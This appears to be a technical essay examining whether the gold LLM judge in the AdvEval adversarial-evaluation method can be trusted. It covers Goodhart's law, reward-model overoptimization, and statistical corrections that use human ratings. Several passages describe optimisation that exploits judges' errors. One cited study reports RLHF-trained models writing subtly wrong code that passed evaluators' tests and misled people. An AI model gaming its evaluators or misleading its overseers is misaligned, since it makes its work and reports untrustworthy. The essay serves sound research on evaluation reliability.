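Bukharin and colleagues kept their large judges out of the search and still suspected that some bad responses had fooled them. There is more reason to worry about AdvEval, where the judge's score is part of what the search tries to increase. Write e for the gold evaluator's error on a text, so that gold = human + e, where "human" is the rating people would give. With α = 1, the feedback score for an R+ text is then

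gold − victim = (human − victim) + e.

Chen and colleagues want texts for which the part in brackets is large. But the search uses only the total, which rises just as much when the judge overrates a text by 30 points as when the victim underrates it by another 30. For R− texts, the sign of e flips, so the search favours texts that the judge underrates.

A judge can therefore agree with people almost perfectly on ordinary text and still be wrong about many of the texts that a search returns. If the victim badly underrates one candidate in 50 and the judge badly overrates one in 1,000, the judge will look nearly flawless on a random sample. But the search keeps only the candidates on which the two disagree, and about one in 21 of those is the judge's mistake. If a better victim badly underrates only one candidate in 1,000, half of the apparent successes will be errors by the same judge. False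 successes should therefore make up the largest share of apparent successes against the evaluators that are hardest to fool.

The usual agreement figures may also overstate how useful the judge is in a search. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes an audit by Landesberg that used a judge to pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's overall correlation with the reference labels badly overstated its usefulness for picking, because much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. If every system answers some prompts well, a judge can raise its correlation by giving those answers high scores, but this doesn't help a search, which compares different answers to the same prompt.

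### How a measure fails under selection

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms, which often occur together. The paper uses G for the goal and M for the measure that stands in for it. In text rating, G is the rating people would give and M is the judge's score.

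In the simplest mechanism, called regressional, M is G plus random noise. A judge that scores the same reply 78 one time and 90 another has this kind of noise. The highest-scoring of 300 candidates is probably a good reply whose score was also raised by noise, so the score overstates its quality, and the overstatement grows with the number of candidates. Only an exact measure would avoid this. The mechanism is fairly harmless compared with the others, because a higher score usually still means a better text.

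Extremal failure is more serious. Researchers observe the link between M and G on ordinary texts, but the search may produce texts very unlike these. One possibility is that the measure was always too simple. For example, longer answers tend to contain more information, so an evaluator that rewards length works well until a search produces answers that ramble for pages. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) cites research finding that model judges favour longer answers and more agreeable ones.

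The relationship may also change beyond a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limits. The equivalent in dialogue might be sarcasm, which a judge tuned on literal small talk could get wrong nearly every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes these extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the change is sharp and often comes with little or no warning.

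Causal failure happens when someone changes a text to raise M. Good summaries often contain exact figures, because a writer who has read the article closely will include them. A judge that gives credit for figures will be right about most summaries that people write. If a generator starts inserting figures, the scores go up but the summaries get no more accurate, since the figures were only a sign of careful reading.

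Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals, such as a company that knows which model judges a leaderboard and trains its chatbot to suit that model's preferences. Nobody in AdvEval has an interest in deceiving the judge, but an automatic loop can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports cases in which a program that repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise the score a judge gave ended up imitating the judge's phrasing.

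These mechanisms don't all do the same amount of damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, and that rare but very large errors are the dangerous kind. A rare type of text that a judge rates 95 and people rate 10 may therefore matter more than an error of a few points on every text, even though it would barely affect an agreement figure.

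### The experiment with a gold reward model

The best-known measurements of this effect come from reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how hard one can optimise against a reward model before the responses get worse. Measuring small differences at many stages of the optimisation would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they used a model instead, as Chen and colleagues did later.

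The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, called it the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used a language model to write pairs of responses to the same prompts, and marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised responses against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

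They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model itself so that its responses score higher on the proxy.

To describe how much optimisation had taken place, they measured how far the resulting responses had moved from the model's original behaviour. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model still gives every response with its original probability, and grows as formerly unlikely responses become common. They worked with its square root, d = √KL. For best-of-n there is a formula for the divergence:

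KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm.

The gold score R, counted from the average of the unoptimised model, followed a different curve for each method:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

This α is unrelated to the weight α in AdvEval. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. Their values depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on.

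The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the peak is at d = 2 and the gold score is 1. A distance of 2 means a KL of 4, which corresponds to about 147 candidates.

| Candidates (n) | KL | d | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
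| 300 | 4.71 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score can't fall as n grows, because adding candidates to a set never lowers its highest proxy score. Someone who saw only the proxy score would pick the bottom row. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation shows that the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, at a value of βd.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it predicted the results well. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, allowed higher gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the responses didn't make the gold score peak any earlier. A penalty for drifting from the original model, a common safeguard in reinforcement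 learning, had only the same effect as stopping sooner.

They used Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to explain the curves. Suppose that noise is the only problem, that it averages zero, and that noise and quality both follow a normal distribution. Then the expected quality of a text with proxy score s is

mean + (s − mean) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the variance of quality is three times that of the noise, three quarters of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. Under this formula the expected quality always rises with the score, so regressional failure of this kind can't explain why the gold scores eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, as the responses moved away from those the proxy was trained on. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure.

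The curves are averages over many prompts, and scores on individual prompts vary much more erratically. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from ten candidates, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. AdvEval returns one text per item, so even a reliable average curve would be little help in judging whether a particular text is a false success.

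### What the later work changes

Gao and colleagues' gold measure was a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with GPT-4 as the judge. They studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train a language model on preference data without building a separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far a model could drift from its starting point. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and a model's win rate was the share of comparisons it won.

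Win rates climbed and then dropped as the models moved further from where they started. Models with loose limits tended to do best after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three training methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a parabola in d fitted them about equally well, so the general pattern has better support than any exact equation for it.

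GPT-4 judged these models but had no influence on their training. The result therefore gives some support for using strong judges, because it suggests that they can detect the damage when training has optimised something other than their judgements.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues had varied the data too, but found no clean rule. Using a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

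σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the optimisation is allowed, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the proportion of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. While K is smaller, more optimisation can help. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support any further gain, so extra optimisation doesn't help and may do harm.

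To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They found the highest gold score that each proxy could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. These peaks rose almost linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² between 0.947 and 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit). Log M fit nearly as well, and slightly better in two of the ten settings. Under either fit, the peaks rise slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log M by only 40%.

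Gao and colleagues' curves already let researchers predict the highest gold score for a proxy of a given size. Aouad and colleagues add a rule for matching the amount of optimisation to the amount of data, which is that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a language model. It would also be hard to apply to AdvEval, because nobody can say what M is for PaLM 2 as a judge of dialogue. The model learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is a reason to expect a generous limit but doesn't give a value for M.

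### Two roles for a gold score

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the gold score is true by definition and the optimiser never works on it directly. When the gold reward model ranked the pothole above the sponge, it was wrong by any human standard, but that experiment treated its ranking as the truth. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want.

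AdvEval's gold score is an estimate of a human rating, so it can be wrong, and it is part of the objective that the search optimises. Despite its name, AdvEval's gold evaluator therefore corresponds to the proxy in Gao and colleagues' work. The human rating, which the search never receives, corresponds to their gold reward model.

The gold standard in one study can be similar to a model attacked in another. Aouad and colleagues' gold standard belongs to the same Nemotron family as one of the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked successfully.

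The general warning applies to AdvEval too. A score that a search is trying to raise will tend to overstate quality, and you can't tell from the score alone by how much. Afrin and Shihab prove a version of this for panels of judges: if all the judges share an error, no analysis of their scores can detect it without an outside measure of quality. A rising gold score is therefore poor evidence that human ratings are rising. Better proxies probably help here too, which is a good reason to use the strongest judge available. But large general models can still be exploited, and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found this easy to do with reinforcement learning against prompted judges of maths answers.

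The fitted values of α and β don't carry over to a prompted PaLM 2. They describe particular proxies that learned from a particular gold model, and PaLM 2 is a very different kind of judge.

The objectives also differ. Gao and colleagues pushed the proxy score as high as it would go, whereas an R+ attack requires only a gold score above 70 and a much lower score from the victim. The generator often writes good replies without guidance from the judge, so the search may not need to push the gold score very hard.

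The results against weak victims are therefore fairly safe. BLEU underrates good replies that use different words from the reference, and a search can find them without exploiting the judge's errors. Results against a strong victim are less safe. If the victim consistently scores good replies correctly, the easiest remaining way to open a wide gap between its scores and the judge's may be to find a bad reply that the judge overrates.

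### Whether a few hundred candidates are enough to do harm

A defender of AdvEval can reply that its search is too small for this to matter much. Picking the best of 300 independent responses, to match AdvEval's budget, gives a KL of 4.7, and in the worked example the gold score at that point is still within 1% of its peak. Reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further, so its failures may be weak evidence about a short search.

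Afrin and Shihab's mathematics gives this reply some support. They show that if very large errors are rare enough, the amount by which the winning score overstates quality grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 300 candidates to 60,000 raises that part of the limit by only 39%. But this also means that it has already reached 72% of its 60,000-candidate value at 300, so if the judge's errors are large, stopping at 300 doesn't avoid most of the problem.

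The comparison with best-of-n also understates how strongly AdvEval's search optimises against the judge. Best-of-n draws its candidates independently, whereas AdvEval's generator builds on the best earlier attempts, so if an early candidate scores well because of the judge's error, later ones can repeat the error and enlarge it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection, where each generation grows out of the winners of the last, as an important case of selection pressure. The best-of-n formula for KL doesn't apply to AdvEval's search, and 300 candidates may take it much further than a KL of 4.7. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to adaptive searches, but only if the judge's errors remain just as well behaved once the search has reacted to earlier scores, which critics of a fixed judge doubt.

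So the reply could be right for some judges and victims and wrong for others, and this would be fairly easy to check. People could rate the leading candidate for each item after 10, 30, 100 and 300 attempts. With 100 items and three raters per candidate, that makes 1,200 ratings, or ten hours' work at 30 seconds each. If the gold scores kept improving after the human ratings had levelled off, the search would have gone on too long.

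## The case for a judge corrected by a sample of human ratings

The gold scores can't show whether a search has exploited the victim's errors or the judge's, but people can find out by rating the texts the search returns. One possible compromise is to use the judge to guide the search and base any claim about the result on human ratings.

The compromise is affordable because people rate only the final text the search returns for each item. At the pace and pay assumed earlier, three ratings for each of 100 final texts would take 2.5 hours and cost $24 to $60, whereas rating every candidate would take up to 750 hours.

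At that price, a team testing one evaluator on 100 items can have people rate all the final texts. But 100 items give only a rough estimate of the attacks' success rate, however good the ratings are. If half the attacks succeed, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,400 items. For a test of that size, having the judge rate all the texts and people rate only a sample becomes attractive.

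### Correcting for the judge's error rates

One way to combine the two comes from medical screening, where a test also misses some cases and raises some false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It needs four quantities:

- θ is the share of texts that people would call good, which is what the tester wants to know.
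- p is the share that the judge calls good.
- q₁, the judge's sensitivity, is the share of good texts that it calls good.
- q₀, its specificity, is the share of bad texts that it calls bad.

The judge's share contains the good texts it recognised and the bad ones it let through:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

To estimate q₁ and q₀, people label a calibration set of texts that the judge has also rated.

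If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 labels 60% of the final texts good, the corrected share is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. As a check, if 50 of 100 texts are good, the judge labels 45 of the good texts and 15 of the bad ones as good, which makes 60.

This judge overestimates the share of good texts when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is higher, so attacks look more alike than they are. If 20% of one attack's texts are good and 90% of another's are, the judge rates 42% and 84% as good, which shrinks the gap from 70 points to 42.

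The corrected figure is uncertain for two reasons: the judge has rated a limited number of texts, and people have labelled even fewer. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of texts in the test set, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good texts in the calibration set. More verdicts from the judge shrink the first term but do nothing for the other two.

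Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, using 1,000 judged texts and 200 labelled ones. The usual 95% interval around the judge's raw share almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six chat models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers. Correction removed most of the bias, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

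### Error rates don't carry over

The 50% in the worked example depends heavily on the specificity. If the judge lets through half of the bad texts in the search's output, its specificity on that output is 0.5, and the corrected share is (0.6 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.5 − 1), or 25%. A tester who used the specificity measured on ordinary replies would report 50%, twice the true share.

Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the calibration and test sets contain different proportions of good texts, provided the judge's error rates on good texts and on bad texts are the same in both sets. A search tends to break that condition because it keeps the bad texts that the judge mistakes for good ones. The human sample therefore has to come from the search's own output, and a sample from a search of 30 candidates may not be valid for a search of 300.

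A judge's error rates can vary a lot with the model it is marking, even when nobody is optimising against the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had models mark two other models' answers to exam questions. He measured each judge's accuracy as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than guessing. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when marking answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. On maths the two figures were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40.

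Sharing one calibration between two models can reverse a comparison, and in Fiedler's biology test it produced a confident verdict in favour of the worse model. The correction divides by his measure of the judge's accuracy, so a difference in the judge's error rates on the two models distorts the comparison more when the judge is weak. In one of his simulations, correcting with shared error rates left the comparison further from the truth than not correcting.

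AdvEval and TextFooler would therefore need separate human samples. TextFooler's search doesn't use the gold score, so it can't adapt to the judge's mistakes. If a tester measured the judge's specificity on TextFooler's output and applied that figure to both attacks, the corrected results would probably overstate AdvEval's success.

A judge's accuracy may also vary across the outputs of a single attack. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and includes a version with separate rates for different groups of outputs. A tester could use that version to set separate error rates for short, blunt replies and long, polished ones, though each group would need some human labels.

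The formula also fails when applied only to AdvEval's successful R+ attacks. An R+ attack counts as a success only if the gold score is above 70, so the judge has rated all of these texts good. Its sensitivity on them is therefore 1 and its specificity is 0, and the formula gives 0/0. The tester has to include the failed attacks and redefine the label, so that θ is the share of final texts that would pass both thresholds if a human rating replaced the gold score.

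### Prediction-powered inference

A second method works directly with scores and doesn't need error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many predictions from a machine-learning model, such as predicted protein structures. Treating the predictions as if they were measurements can lead to false conclusions, and ignoring them wastes information. Their method uses the measurements to estimate how far off the predictions are on average, then subtracts that amount:

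estimate = (mean judge score on N unrated texts) − (mean of judge score − human score on n rated texts).

They call the subtracted part the rectifier. The 95% interval around the estimate is

± 1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human)/n + variance of judge/N).

For example, suppose a search returns 2,200 R+ texts and people rate a random 200 of them. The gold score averages 84 on the other 2,000. On the 200, it averages 85 and the human ratings average 70, so the rectifier is 15 and the estimated human average for the search's output is 84 − 15 = 69. If the standard deviation is 20 for the differences between gold and human scores and 8 for the gold scores, the margin of error is 2.8 points either way.

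The correction works however badly the search has exploited the judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about the accuracy of the predictions. Their basic version requires only that the rated and unrated items come from the same distribution, which a random sample of the final texts ensures. If the search has found many texts that the judge overrates, those texts appear in the sample and increase the rectifier.

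But the judge may not save much work. If the human ratings in the example have a standard deviation of 22, the 200 human ratings alone would give a margin of 3.0 points, and about 240 would match the combined method. The search has pushed nearly all the gold scores into a narrow band at the top, so they are little help in predicting which texts people will like best.

With a poor judge, this version can even do worse than the human ratings alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a weighted version that avoids the problem. For yes/no verdicts, it amounts to

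human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the rest − judge's share in the sample).

A weight λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's verdicts. For the judge in the worked example, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and half the texts good, the best weight is 0.625 when N is much larger than n. If people call 48% of the sample good, while the judge calls 58% of the sample and 60% of the rest good, the estimate is 48 + 0.625 × 2, or about 49%. The estimate rises because the judge's lower rate on the sample suggests that the sample contains slightly too few good texts.

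The variance formulas make it possible to compare the methods. With 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the 95% margins for the two versions of the worked example are:

| | Specificity 0.7, 50% good | Specificity 0.5, 25% good |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.0 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±8.9 points | ±15.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±5.5 points | ±5.6 points |

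The correction for error rates does worse here than leaving out the judge. According to Lee and colleagues, when half the texts are good, a judge must be right about at least 85% of the good texts and 85% of the bad ones before their method beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closer ones. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough.

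Their method can reuse one calibration set across several test sets, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. An adversarial search needs a fresh sample anyway, so this advantage disappears and the weighted method is the better choice.

### How many human ratings a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. They compare the number of human labels needed with and without a judge. For yes/no verdicts and a random sample, the judge can make each human label worth at most

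1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. No unbiased method can do better, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

They then show when this number must be small. Let b be the true score, such as the share of attacks that really succeeded, and let a be the share of texts on which the judge's verdict matches the human one. If

0.5 ≤ a ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most 0.5, and a judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

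Suppose an attack really succeeds on 90% of items and the judge matches people on 90% of its verdicts. A judge that always recorded a success would agree with people that often but would not help. Another judge with the same agreement might never record a false success but miss one real success in nine. Its ρ² would be 0.44, so 200 human labels combined with its verdicts would be as informative as 360 human labels alone. The limit therefore matters for AdvEval, where the recorded success rates for dialogue are between 85% and 93%.

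Suppose a lab wants to measure how often a victim evaluator sorts replies correctly into good and bad, counting the gold evaluator's verdicts as correct. If the victim is at least as accurate as the judge, using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels the lab needs.

Without human labels, the lab could get the ranking of victims backwards. If several victims are right wherever the judge is right, and also right in some places where the judge is wrong, the judge will mark those extra correct answers as errors and give the best victim the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes/no classification and illustrate it with GPT-4 grading a series of hypothetical improvements on Claude Sonnet.

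In their experiments, the judge could usually cut the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, even when it was somewhat stronger than the model under evaluation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, only the much weaker Llama 2 7B allowed a larger saving when the judge gave yes/no verdicts. When the judge gave probabilities instead, the saving for Llama 3 70B also slightly exceeded a factor of two. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model under evaluation could in theory cut the labels needed by up to a factor of four, so a strong judge may still save many labels when the evaluator being fooled is something like BLEU.

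High agreement is also a weak guarantee when a tester compares two attacks without correcting the judge. If the judge matches people on a share a of the texts, its estimate of a success rate can be off by as much as 1 − a in either direction. The better attack is therefore certain to score higher only if the true gap is larger than 2(1 − a). At 85% agreement, the judge's errors could account for a recorded lead of up to 30 points. AdvEval leads the best older attacks by 32 to 63 points in five of the six comparisons, which is more than those errors alone could explain. At 80% agreement, the limit rises to 40 points, and only the leads for R+ dialogue and R+ summaries exceed it.

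None of this makes the judge less useful during the search, where its scores only need to lead to good candidates and can be biased without distorting the final estimate. With up to 30,000 candidates and 100 final texts, the judge does more than 99% of the rating even if people rate every final text.

### Testing the judge as one more rater

A team still has to decide whether a judge is good enough to guide a search. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a test with a yes/no answer. It works like this:

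1. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 texts, and so does the judge.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each text, the researcher measures how far the judge's score is from the remaining people's scores (by root mean squared error), then does the same for the person left out.
3. The judge's share is the proportion of texts on which it is at least as close as that person. The person's share is the proportion on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
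4. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

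Suppose three people rate a reply 80, 75 and 40, and the judge gives it 85. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person's rating and the judge's with the other two. When the third person is left out, the judge's root-mean-square error is 8 and the person's is 38. When the first person is left out, the judge's error is 33 and the person's is 29.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, none passed on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, or on MT-Bench, the benchmark on which Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. With four rated examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on SummEval. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

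Those models are old now, but more recent results are still mixed. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to collections in which different people rated different texts, which is common in crowdsourcing. It compares agreement within all-human panels with agreement after a model replaces one member. About 100 items are often enough for the test. The models passed it in about half of the setups.

It is reasonable to guide a search with a judge that has passed the Calderon test on ordinary replies, but that pass can't support the search's results. The test measures how often the judge is closer than a person, not by how much. A judge that is slightly closer on 90 texts and wildly wrong on 10 would pass easily, even though those 10 are the kind of text a search would look for. Repeating the test on the final texts would help, but the average size of the judge's errors on them would be more informative.

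### When people are the weak point

A correction can only bring the judge's scores closer to those of the people who supplied the ratings. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth and assume that raters agree or that some rule settles their disagreements, but neither assumption can safely be made about text quality.

People can also be misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how accurately people judged models' answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people approve of. After training, the models wrote some partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. Their code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

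AdvEval doesn't optimise human approval directly, so its texts should mislead people less than texts optimised for that approval would. But Chen and colleagues tuned their dialogue judge to match human ratings, so it may share some of the raters' weaknesses. If a fluent summary with a false detail fools both the judge and a hurried rater into giving it the same score, prediction-powered inference won't correct the error.

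Adding raters helps when their mistakes are independent. If each rater is right about a text 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. But if a text misleads most people, so that each rater has only a 30% chance of judging it correctly, extra raters make the verdict worse, and a majority of three is right just 22% of the time.

Having experts rate misleading texts is a better remedy, because they may notice what others miss. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to any biased rater, including poorly instructed crowd workers. If crowd workers are less accurate than the system under test, their labels may be much less useful than experts' labels. A team could have crowd workers rate all the final texts and experts check a random sample, then use the same formulas to correct the crowd workers' ratings.

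Raters can also spend more time on each text, and so judge it more carefully, if they read only the final texts instead of candidates in every round of the search. Three people who each spend ten minutes checking a summary against its article would need 50 hours in total for 100 texts. Rating 30,000 candidates with the same care would take 15,000 hours.

Some tasks also have answers that a rater can check. In AdvEval's question-writing task, a rater can look in the article to see whether the supplied answer fits the question. *Judging the Judges* (2024) tested 11 models as judges on relatively straightforward questions where people largely agreed, because a judge that struggles with those should be used cautiously on harder tasks. It notes that people often disagree when they compare two responses, which makes model judges hard to assess. The programming example suggests some caution about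 checkable tasks too, since a check is only as reliable as its tests.

Dialogue replies often have no single correct rating, even with more time or expertise. A rater could reasonably give "I have never had it" a low score because it is unhelpful, or a middling one because it is honest. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that judges ranked best when raters had to choose one answer could be among the worst when the comparison allowed for several correct ones. This happened because people and judges resolved ambiguous cases differently.

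In an adversarial test, raters could mark every score they would accept for a text. The tester would then count an R− success only if the highest acceptable score was below 30 and more than 40 points below the victim's score. This would miss some of the victim's real errors, but it would keep differences of taste between the judge and the raters from counting as errors.

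## Does averaging repeated ratings remove the errors that matter?

AdvEval's gold score is the mean of eight ratings of the same text by the same model. Chen and colleagues use this procedure, which they call self-agreement, because they had seen model judges give unstable scores. They tested the search without the gold evaluator but not with one rating or twenty instead of eight, so their results don't show what the repetition contributes.

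Repetition removes a judge's random errors but leaves the errors it makes every time. A search selects texts that benefit from either kind.

### Self-consistency is a different method

The name self-agreement resembles self-consistency, a method from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) for problems that take several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic word problems. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researcher samples several of these chains of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. If five of eight chains end at 42 and the other three end at 36, 40 and 48, the answer is 42. This tends to work because reasoning can go wrong in many ways, so incorrect chains usually end at different answers, while correct chains all end at the same one.

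Self-agreement doesn't have this advantage. AdvEval's judge outputs only a score, so there are no separate chains of reasoning to compare, and the quality of a reply has no single correct value. The eight ratings are draws from the judge's probability distribution over scores. If that distribution is centred on the wrong score, averaging eight draws gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

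Taking a majority vote can make the error worse. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, shows that if a wrong answer is the most frequent one, more samples only make it look more certain. Suppose a judge calls a particular bad reply good 60% of the time. A majority of 11 verdicts is then wrong 75% of the time, and a majority of 51 is wrong 93% of the time. The average of the verdicts would stay near 60%, which at least shows that the judge's verdicts are split.

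### Mean, median, majority or weighted score

The same difference appears when the ratings are numbers. Here are two invented sets of eight ratings:

| Ratings | Mean | Median | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85, 90, 80, 85, 90, 85, 85, 10 | 76 | 85 | 85 |
| 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 20, 20, 20 | 64 | 90 | 90 |

In the top row, the 10 looks like a mistake, and it lowers the mean by several points without changing the median. In the bottom row, the judge's ratings fall into two widely separated groups. The median and the most common rating don't show this split, and both would pass AdvEval's threshold of 70 for a good text, but the mean wouldn't. A text that the judge sometimes rates 20 seems suspect in an adversarial search, so the mean is a sensible choice. The mean is also more precise when the noise follows a normal distribution, where the median can need up to 57% more ratings to be equally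 precise.

The fourth option is the probability-weighted score that Vasselli and colleagues used, with p(x) as the model's probability for a score of x:

S = Σ x · p(x).

G-Eval, an earlier method for scoring text with GPT-4, also uses this kind of score. If the judge outputs only a score, and repeated ratings are sampled from the same probabilities used to compute S, their mean approaches S as the number of ratings grows. One call can therefore give the same result as averaging an unlimited number of ratings.

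The weighted score requires the model's probabilities for the possible scores. Chen and colleagues assumed access only to the model's output text, so they had to sample. A 100-point scale also has far more possible scores than a five-point one, which is a problem if a service reveals only the few most likely. Where the probabilities are available, paying for eight ratings makes little sense. But the weighted score removes only the sampling noise, so a judge that confidently overrates a text will still overrate it.

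### What the average leaves behind

Take "quality" to mean the rating that people would give a text. Each of the judge's ratings is then

rating = quality + judge bias + judge noise.

The noise changes from one rating to the next and averages zero. The bias is whatever error remains however often the judge repeats the rating. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the mean of k ratings has an expected squared error of

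bias² + σ²/k.

With a bias of 10 points and σ = 12, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 15.6 points for one rating, 10.9 for the mean of eight, and 10 for an unlimited number. Eight ratings give most of the possible improvement, but about two thirds of the original error remains. Mouzouni gives a similar breakdown for model judges in general and describes the bias term as irreducible because querying the judge more times doesn't reduce it.

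Some of the bias may be the same for every text. A judge that marks everything 15 points too low still ranks candidates correctly, but its bias changes which ones pass AdvEval's fixed thresholds. An R− success requires a gold score below 30, and a middling text that people rate 44 would meet that requirement because the judge would give it 29. The judge would also miss genuine R+ texts, because a reply that people rate 80 would get only 65.

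The rest of the bias varies from text to text. A judge might overrate replies that sound confident or underrate jokes. This part does affect the ranking, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

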